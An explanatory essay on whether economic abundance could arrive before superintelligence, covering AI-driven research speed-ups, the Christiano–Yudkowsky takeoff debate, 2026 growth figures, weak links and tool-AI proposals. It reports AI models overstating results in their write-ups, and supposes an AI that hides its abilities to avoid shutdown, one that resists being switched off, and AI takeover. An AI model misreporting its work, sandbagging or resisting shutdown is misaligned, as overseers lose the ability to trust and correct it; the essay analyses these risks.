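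That average is below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, and the team thinks the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only 4 per cent. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change, so the newest models could already have crossed the threshold. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, which is enough to cross it.

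AI is doing more of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. METR measures the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. If the recent trend continues, Chan and colleagues expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take a skilled person several months.

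AI has done less well in trials of original research. In an October trial, Owen and Bye tested whether AI could invent a training method. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2 per cent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

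AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which AI agents tackled the central question of an unpublished research paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the work and rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the result is consistent with Owen and Bye's.

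Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

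The two statements may not conflict. AI could be doing much of the research while ideas get harder to find, which would keep overall progress on its old trend, as the model predicts when r is close to one. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October report is better evidence about the period it covers, because it contained measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's remark was a general description by an executive with a product to promote.

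None of this reveals much about unreleased models. Owen and Bye tested publicly available models, and DeepMind's measurements describe a period that had already ended. Companies use new models for their own research first, so an explosion would begin where outsiders can't see it. Outsiders could find out much sooner if companies reported how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and how much each new model adds to research productivity. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory.

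## Would the economy visibly accelerate before superintelligence arrives?

If AI becomes powerful gradually, world output should start to grow unusually fast some years before superintelligence arrives. Everyone would notice the boom, even if AI companies kept their new models secret. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the dangers of AI, have long disagreed about whether to expect this warning. Christiano stated his side as a prediction about economic growth, so anyone can check it against the statistics.

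### Christiano's prediction

In 2018, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, where "takeoff" means AI's rise from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. It is slow only compared with the alternative, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten blog post summarising the debate, says world output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which implies growth of just under 3 per cent a year.

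Christiano mainly argues that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before a good one. Before anyone has AI that can double output in a year, somebody should have AI that can raise it by, say, 50 per cent. He expected years to pass between the two, and he expected companies to use the weaker AI widely because it would already be very valuable. Superintelligence would then appear in a world already transformed by very powerful but less capable AI.

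History mostly supports Christiano. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, so by this measure even the Industrial Revolution was gradual. Christiano had chosen the factor of four because he thought a fast takeoff defined that way would have no precedent, and he accepted that this was wrong. But the figures for such early times are mostly guesses about population, and he suspected that better data would make the two jumps look smaller.

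Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance in 2018 and later raised this to between 40 and 50 per cent, mostly for cases that only just miss his four-year condition.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no warning

Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at its usual pace until AI abruptly killed everyone. He endorsed a colleague's summary that put the chance of Christiano's four-year doubling of output far below 30 per cent, because so many separate things would have to happen. Researchers would have to build AI good enough to double output but not good enough to lead to superintelligence within four years. Businesses would have to adopt it across the whole economy in that time, and governments would have to let them.

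Regulation and slow adoption were a large part of Yudkowsky's case. A self-driving car needs government approval before it can add to GDP, and he thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy one. Faster invention may also do little by itself. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time if testing and approval take months.

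An AI might also hide its abilities. If it wanted to overpower humanity but could not yet do so, its best plan would be to seem weaker than it was, so that nobody switched it off. Meanwhile, it would contribute less to the economy than it could.

Finally, Yudkowsky expected a large jump in capability. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they don't have a tenth of our influence on the world. A small change in design seems to have made language, science and engineering possible together, and he thought AI might make a similar jump. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies try hard to make each model more useful, so they are unlikely to miss such a large improvement. Yudkowsky also thought an intelligence explosion could take AI far past humans very quickly, while Christiano thought AI would be mediocre at improving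 itself before it was good at it.

Events since then have fit Christiano's view of the jump better than Yudkowsky's. AI has improved through a long series of models, most of them somewhat better than the last, although a jump could still come later. Yudkowsky's view of adoption has held up better, as the growth figures below show.

### A slow takeoff can still look fast

Christiano has pointed out that a takeoff might meet his definition of slow and still give little warning. Suppose AI can replace people in any job, so that total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. People's output stays at 100, and AI's output triples every year.

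| Year | AI's output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if people's own output grew by even 0.6 per cent a year, so this only just counts as a slow takeoff. In the first year, AI adds 2.4 percentage points to growth, an increase that could also come from a good year for the economy. Three years later, growth is 50 per cent. If AI's output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, because the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only half as much as people.

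When Christiano made this point, he thought the output of general-purpose AI was growing more than threefold a year. He expected the takeoff to be slower than in this example, partly because AI would need people's help for some time. He also suggested watching AI companies' revenue. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transformed the economy, a slow takeoff would be very likely.

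### GDP and power

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that GDP is a poor measure of how powerful AI has become, because faster growth results from AI's abilities and lags behind them. He cares more about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, and thinks it could easily come before growth picks up. Winning a political struggle may take less time than building factories. Early AI may also be too expensive for ordinary work. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run could guide a political movement, but companies couldn't afford to replace their staff with it.

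Kokotajlo uses European colonialism to show that power can shift long before economic growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers controlled the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output was still growing at about its old pace and did not speed up much until around 1850. But the shift in power took two centuries, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on such analogies and accepts that growth might speed up first.

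This matters for anyone hoping to find a warning in economic data. It is less relevant to whether abundance comes before superintelligence, because an AI could take power without being superintelligent.

### The record up to December 2026

AI's achievements in 2026 would have seemed extraordinary when Christiano and Yudkowsky were debating. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano counts hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

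The economy has changed much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. According to Axios, the government's revised estimate is that third-quarter GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. The table compares these figures with Christiano's thresholds.

| | Growth per year | Time to double |
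|---|---|---|
| US output per hour, past year | 2.1% | 33 years |
| World output, recent decades | 2.8% | 25 years |
| US GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Slow takeoff | 19% | 4 years |
| Explosive growth | 100% | 1 year |

The 4.3 per cent growth rate is high for a rich country, but it covers a single quarter, and part of it came from building AI rather than using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre proves useful. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026. The macroeconomists surveyed expect growth to continue, and they think a collapse in this spending is the most likely cause of the next recession. Output per hour is a better sign of whether AI is making people more productive, and it has not accelerated.

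Christiano's prediction is also about the whole world. If the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent in a year, a country with a quarter of world output would have to grow by about 67 per cent to raise world growth to 19 per cent.

### What a takeover within three years would imply

In November 2026, Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports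 that he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at close to 50 per cent if AI companies take no active steps to prevent it.

These dates leave very little time for a slow takeoff. Suppose AI takes over at the end of 2029 and output then doubles within a year. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must also double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. The world economy probably grew by about 3 per cent in 2026, which is nearly over, so it would need to grow by 25 per cent a year in the other three years. The table repeats the calculation for other dates.

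| One-year doubling begins at the end of | Years of ordinary growth already in the four-year period | Growth needed in the remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 83% |
| 2028 | 2 | 37% a year |
| 2029 | 1 | 25% a year |
| 2030 | 0 | 19% a year |

Current figures show no sign that world growth is about to rise from 3 per cent to 25. If Christiano's warning is right and explosive growth immediately follows the takeover, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by his own definition. This doesn't contradict his earlier defence of a slow takeoff, because he then thought AI would most likely transform the world in the 2030s, which would have given weaker AI several more years to spread.

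However, explosive growth might not immediately follow superintelligence. Binder's automated economy takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If that held even with superintelligence in charge, output would double in four years before it doubled in one. The takeoff would then count as slow under Christiano's test, even though the economy had looked ordinary on the day superintelligence arrived. The test only compares growth rates, so a slow takeoff does not prove that the economy accelerated before superintelligence.

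A slow takeoff would not bring abundance first either. The economy would double once in four years, but affluence for all needs about 3.3 doublings. For affluence to come first, growth would have to stay very high for several more years without anyone building a superintelligence.

In the preferred scenario of *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Output grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and then by about 100 per cent a year until 2037, which would multiply it tenfold by around 2035. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* calls the premise absurd and objects mainly to the economics. The scenario still shows how much time abundance would need, and that people might have to delay superintelligence deliberately to allow for it.

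### Why output has not followed capability

The simplest explanation is that businesses adopt new technology slowly. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, a quarter of American businesses use AI, and over 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Using AI for something is also easier than reorganising a company around it. The productivity gains from computers were also delayed. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

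Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. At that rate, an economy doubles in 14 to 18 years. They add that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

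Official statistics may also miss some of what AI does. Statisticians calculate real GDP by combining very different goods according to their prices, so it is not a quantity of anything, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in an Epoch AI podcast. New goods also make comparisons over time difficult. The proof of a famous conjecture, for example, may be worth a great deal to mathematicians but add almost nothing to GDP. Still, mismeasurement can't be hiding a slow takeoff. The statistics would have to miss about 16 percentage points of growth every year, and a boom that size would also show up in physical quantities such as electricity and steel production.

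Another possibility is that AI is less capable at ordinary work than its best results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the longest tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The forecasts put the length of these tasks at 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times what Google observes. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. If current models also lack basic learning abilities, as Patel thinks, companies that adopted AI everywhere tomorrow would still gain less than its results in mathematics suggest.

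Finally, AI capabilities may really be growing faster than economic output, because AI is best at work that makes up a small part of the economy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that each speed-up leads to another, which the evidence on AI research does not yet establish. If the extrapolation is right, AI research could accelerate for that whole year without visibly affecting world GDP.

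These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If slow adoption is the main cause, productivity should rise first in the industries that adopted AI earliest, such as computing and publishing. If AI is not yet good enough at ordinary work, even heavy users should see only modest gains. We can't tell these explanations apart from the growth rate of the whole economy. Weak links may also slow growth for a long time, as Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

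### What ordinary growth says about superintelligence

Since Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth right up to the end, it is tempting to take ordinary growth as a sign that the end is close. But growth would also be ordinary if superintelligence were decades away. Suppose someone considers three futures equally likely:

- superintelligence within three years, after a visible acceleration
- superintelligence within three years, without one
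- no superintelligence for decades.

Suppose also that ordinary growth today is certain in the last two futures and has a one-in-five chance in the first. Seeing ordinary growth then cuts the probability of the first from 33 to 9 per cent and raises that of each of the others to 45 per cent. The probability of superintelligence within three years falls from 67 to 55 per cent. The numbers are invented, but this probability falls whenever ordinary growth is less likely in the first future than in the others. So today's growth figures are evidence against a gradual takeoff in the next few years, and weak evidence against superintelligence arriving in that time at all.

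According to Constantin, Christiano pointed to the mathematical results and METR's findings about Anthropic in his recent warning, which does not rest on GDP either. People who start with different expectations can accept all of this evidence and still disagree. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that economists and technologists still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause.

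Faster growth would be much more informative. Christiano also predicted that world output would double in eight years before it doubled in two, so growth of about 9 per cent a year would be an early sign of his slow takeoff. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a similar wager on whether US GDP per person will rise by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds are about four to one against.

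## What could keep growth slow even after most work is automated?

Binder's automated economy doubles so quickly because machines do all the work in it. If they did only most of the work, output might grow far more slowly. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work. Machines do the first, people do the second, and output is

Y = 2AL/(A + L),

where A is machine work and L is human work. The elasticity of substitution between them is one half. At the start both equal 1, so output is also 1. The number of people then stays the same while machine work grows.

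| Machine work (A) | Output (Y) | Share of spending that goes to machine work | Wages, against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 10% | 3.2 times |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1% | 3.9 times |
| No limit | 2 | 0% | 4 times |

Even 99 times as much machine work does not quite double output. Production still needs human work, and because nobody can add more of it, output never exceeds twice its starting level.

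### Cost disease

The third column shows what economists call cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. When machine work grows ninefold, its price falls by 96 per cent, so people spend less on it in total even though they use much more of it. Most of their money then goes to work that has not improved. Farming has followed this pattern, as its share of the economy has shrunk while its productivity has risen. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

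*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a more recent example. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent.

Cost disease is no disaster for workers. In the example their wages rise up to fourfold, because they do the one thing that machines can't. But it does limit how much automation can add to output. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and the elasticity is σ, then output is multiplied by

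(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2 per cent of American GDP, and to all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they estimate is a third of GDP.

| Work that machines do without limit | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All computer work | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |

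At an elasticity of one or more, there would be no limit. Most estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital are around 0.5, though these describe economies in which machines could do far less than AGI could. The formula also assumes that people who lose their jobs to machines do nothing else useful, which matters a great deal for Binder's reply below.

### Jones and Tonetti's projections

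Aghion and colleagues show how automation can bring steady growth, as it has for two centuries, even when weak links restrict output. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. They get more done at each, and output grows at a steady rate. In their example, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, however few tasks they have left.

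Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this process by asking ChatGPT to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each of several American industries and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They calculated that at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity (the growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain) would have disappeared if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks.

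Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft projected that AI would raise output above its previous path by only 4 per cent in 2040 and 19 per cent in 2060. They warned that these numbers were "very preliminary" and called the ChatGPT estimates the weak link in their results. In the March draft, the gain by 2060 is down to 13 per cent, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and the assumed elasticity is 0.3 instead of 0.5. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, seems to describe a still later draft with an elasticity of 0.2.

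The March draft also has a much faster projection, in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, which is about twice the rate in the slower projection and already faster than the real economy was growing. It passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two projections as extremes and expect something between them.

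The historical results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti find that in private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

In the slower projection, growth is also almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 per cent to people for ever. Growth later explodes in the first case and falls back to the pace of human improvement in the second. It could therefore be impossible to tell from decades of growth figures which outcome is coming.

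Bayesian Investor accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes the dates. The post argues that the elasticity matters only while the weak links are human labour, and that robots will match people at general physical work around the end of this decade. It therefore predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak link is gone, so the dispute is mostly about how soon robots will be capable enough. The evidence so far favours Jones and Tonetti, because Bayesian Investor extrapolates from the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, while most of the humanoid robots sold so far can do little useful work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to different views of weak links.

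Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking a single link can do great damage, so an AI that excelled only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it made anyone much richer.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether computing was pushing the economy towards a singularity, and in 2021 he still concluded that no singularity was near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the tests, adds others, and updates the results every month. The table gives its readings for July 2026.

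| Nordhaus's test | Reading |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth is rising | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Strong evidence |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Mild to strong, depending on the measure |
| Capital can easily replace labour | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Dropped because the ratio could move either way |
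| More productivity growth is escaping the official accounts | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Of the Lab's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence" overall.

Even the two strong readings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Lab compares recent data with what would be normal if each series had stayed near its 2010 level. A series that has been climbing for decades can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to climb, as both capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets have done.

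One of the added indicators bears directly on Binder's industrial explosion. The Lab calculates what share of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making machines without human labour. The share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet of a self-copying industry. But this is weak evidence about the future, because an explosion that began with automated research would give little warning in economic data, as Trammell and Korinek note.

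### When growth would explode

If machines did all production and technology did not improve, the economy would grow at a fast but constant rate, as in Binder's calculations. Aghion and colleagues find that if technology also improved steadily, the growth rate would keep rising, though output would stay finite at every date.

Machines could also replace people only in making other machines. Trammell and Korinek show that the stock of machines could then grow very fast without bringing abundance, because human labor would still limit how fast the supply of consumer goods grew.

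The effects of automating research are less certain. If production still requires people, growth explodes only when r, the return on research effort, is above one. The same condition applies to AI software, but r is probably much lower for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek cite one estimate of about 1/3, and another of 3/5 for a workforce that could copy its best researchers instead of hiring less able ones. At either value, automated research would speed up growth for a time but could not by itself make it explode.

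Two further problems could slow automated research. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra researchers would have to wait. An invention also makes money for its inventor only until somebody makes a better one, so companies might stop funding research if inventions came too quickly.

Partly automated production could make up for a low r. In the special case where the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, and machines do all the research, Trammell and Korinek's condition for explosive growth amounts to

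r/(1 − α) > 1,

where α is capital's share of income. That share was about 0.42 in American private business in 2023. With r at 1/3, the left side is 0.57, and α would have to rise above two-thirds. With r at 3/5, it is 1.03, which is already just enough. So a modest disagreement about research decides whether growth explodes. If the elasticity is below one, however, this shortcut fails, and machines must take over every essential task.

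In Trammell and Korinek's main model, output becomes infinite in finite time when machines do all production and all research, however low r is.

### How output could become infinite, and why it won't

The simplest equation for a growth singularity is

dY/dt = cY^(1+e).

Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of cY^e. If e is zero, growth is constant and output never becomes infinite. If e is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises. Rearranging gives

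Y^(−1−e) dY = c dt,

and integrating from a starting output of Y0 gives

Y0^(−e) − Y^(−e) = c e t.

Solving for output,

Y = (Y0^(−e) − c e t)^(−1/e).

The expression in brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(c e Y0^e), when output becomes infinite.

Suppose output starts at 1 and initially grows by 3 per cent a year, so c is 0.03, and e is 1. The singularity comes after about 33 years. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4, and the total never exceeds about 33 years however many doublings follow. Output reaches ten times its starting level after 30 years, so affluence for all would come about three years before the singularity.

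The equation stops making sense in the last few years. After thirty doublings, output would be a billion times as large as at the start, and the next doubling would take half a second, which is too short for any factory to copy itself. If energy use grew in proportion from today's level, it would be up to 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. So e cannot stay above zero forever, although it might stay there long enough to make everyone rich.

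Ideas may also run short. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond. AI could make research better at finding ideas, but it would not change which ideas are there to be found.

They also explain why a superintelligence might face weak links of its own. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. A law of physics limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into useful work, and intelligence can't change that. If thinking is A in the two-task formula and generating power is L, unlimited thinking only doubles output. The superintelligence might get around the limit by inventing a different source of power, but it would still have to build it.

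### If one task in twenty stays human

Binder answers the argument from weak links. If people had to keep doing one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could help with the remaining task. Binder expects that somebody would probably have automated that task too by then.

Suppose five of 100 workers do the one task that machines can't. Once machines take over the other 95 jobs, all 100 people can do that task, so twenty times as much of it gets done. If machines also do twenty times as much of everything else, output rises twentyfold, even if doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another.

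Jones and Tonetti's formula gives lower figures because it leaves workers freed by automation idle, while Trammell and Korinek's version of the model moves them to the remaining tasks. The table shows how far output could rise in each case with unlimited machine work.

| Elasticity between tasks | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers all move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No rise | 20 times |
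| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's figure is therefore the most cautious in the last column. But it holds only if everyone can learn the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and caring for a patient with dementia at night. A former driver might learn some of these tasks in a year or two, but not surgery. If only one in five of the freed workers could switch, 24 people would do the work that five did before, and at the lowest elasticity output would rise less than fivefold, well short of the tenfold rise that affluence for all requires.

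The result also depends on how much work people still have to do. If they had to keep tasks that now take up a fifth of working hours, the twentyfold limit would fall to fivefold. At the lowest elasticity, a tenfold rise is possible only if those tasks take up no more than a tenth of today's working hours.

The second half of Binder's reply is less secure because automating the last tasks would take new technology, which Binder's growth rates deliberately leave out. Twentyfold growth takes 4.3 doublings, or roughly eleven years if the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes two. That is a long time for AI to do research, so the prediction is plausible, but unlike the growth rates, it is not calculated from existing methods.

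Binder accepts that cost disease will make human services expensive compared with manufactured goods, but argues that this does not stop physical production from growing. Similarly, in the two-task example, machine work rose 99-fold while output valued at market prices less than doubled. Jones and Tonetti could therefore be right that GDP will grow slowly even if Binder is right that production of goods such as steel and houses will keep growing. People might own far more things and still struggle to find a human teacher or nurse.

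### Energy, heat and permits

Natural resources limit growth less than many people assume. They account for less than 5 per cent of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no sign that this share is rising much. If it stayed at 5 per cent, ten times as many machines would produce about nine times as much with the same natural resources. Sunlight also delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as the world uses it. With enough energy, people can ease other shortages by extracting metals from poor ores or recovering them from waste.

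Economists often find that energy is hard to replace over a few years but much easier to replace over decades. An economy that doubled every year or two would have little time to adapt, so energy shortages might slow it more than energy's small share of income suggests.

Clean energy also has a limit. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points out that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which would eventually warm the planet even if the energy came from nuclear fusion or solar panels in space. (Panels on the ground add less heat, because sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.) Pueyo expects superintelligence to loosen the limits on growth at first, but thinks rapid growth could soon use up the gain.

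Energy use ten times today's would release waste heat equal to roughly 0.2 per cent of the sunlight at the Earth's surface. The heat a body gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet would need to warm by only about 0.1 or 0.2°C to shed the extra, ignoring effects such as melting ice. With energy use a thousand times today's, the same rough calculation gives more than 10°C. Waste heat would therefore not prevent affluence for all, but within about a decade it would constrain an economy that doubled every year.

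Regulation could slow growth much sooner. Suppose a power station needs two years of permits and two years of construction. If robots build it a hundred times faster, the wait falls from four years to just over two. Permits are the weak link, so the project finishes only about twice as fast, the same gain as in the two-task formula with A at 100. More officials could process applications faster, but they could not shorten a safety trial that has to run for a fixed time.

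Binder expects regulation and slow adoption to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of when abundance will come, but a few years could easily decide whether abundance comes before superintelligence. AI research needs far fewer permits than power stations, factories and houses do, so each year of delay in building them gives researchers another year to reach superintelligence first.

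## Would AI tools short of superintelligence be enough?

Superintelligence can't arrive before abundance if people decide not to build it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks they shouldn't build it and would lose little without it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that governments cap the computing power companies may use to train and run AI, and that developers build controllable tools instead of superintelligence. If such tools could make everyone affluent, abundance would not depend on superintelligence.

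### What counts as a tool

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), their generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and their intelligence (how well they do them). He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the most capable people in all three, a higher standard than doing people's work at a competitive cost. A tool falls short in at least one. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, was highly intelligent but could do nothing else. A small language model can discuss almost anything, but not very well, and it acts only when asked. Systems that are strong in two of the three are more useful and more dangerous. An example is an "oracle" that answers any question brilliantly but never acts on its own.

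Developers could also combine several limited systems into one that is general and very capable. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, sets two conditions for keeping such a system under control. People must make the important decisions themselves. Where the AI does act alone, its makers must state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down, though this would not show that anyone will do so in time. Programmers can already write such proofs for short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do so for much larger ones.

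Aguirre claims that tools can provide almost everything humanity wants from AI by making experts more productive instead of replacing them. Nuclear physics already has physicists, and medicine has biologists and chemists who would gladly use better instruments. Aguirre expects similar gains in education and in democratic decision-making. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost".

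Most of these examples concern knowledge. Material goods are harder to make abundant, because people would have to do whatever work the tools could not. If that work is a weak link, achieving affluence for all with tools would require one person using them to do as much mining, building and nursing as ten people do now. Aguirre's definition does not rule this out. A robot that only lays bricks is a tool even if it works unsupervised. A humanoid robot that can do any manual job is autonomous and fairly general, so it would count as a tool only if its intelligence remained modest.

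### Superintelligence as a service

The engineer Eric Drexler would allow far more capable systems than Aguirre would. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that intelligence is a resource people can direct, like electricity, and need not be a single being with its own aims. He made a similar case in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*.

His model is the way large organisations already work. If a city wanted 50,000 new homes, several AI systems would propose competing plans and others would look for faults in them. Officials would choose a plan. Specialised systems would then design the buildings, order materials and schedule the work, each with a fixed budget and deadline, while separate systems checked the results. Officials could change the plan at any stage. The project could succeed without any one person understanding every part of it, as the Moon landings did.

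Drexler accepts that an AI with an unlimited goal would probably seek resources and resist being switched off, but he thinks this depends on the AI's design, not its intelligence. A system that has to finish one job on time and within budget gains nothing from taking over the world. Drexler also thinks AI systems are unlikely to conspire if developers train them differently from one another and reward some of them for exposing the others' mistakes.

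This design avoids an autonomous agent, but it is still superintelligence, which depends on capability rather than on having goals. Drexler himself calls it "steerable superintelligence" and says it would work with superintelligent ability in every role. Avoiding an autonomous agent could matter enormously for safety, but it matters little for the order of events, since abundance would still come with superintelligence or after it. Aguirre's combined systems would also amount to superintelligence if their parts became good enough.

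Competition could also push people out of the process. If AI takes one day to draft and carry out a plan and officials take four days to review it, a rival who skips the review works five times as fast. The independent researcher Gwern has argued that autonomous agents will outperform tools for similar reasons.

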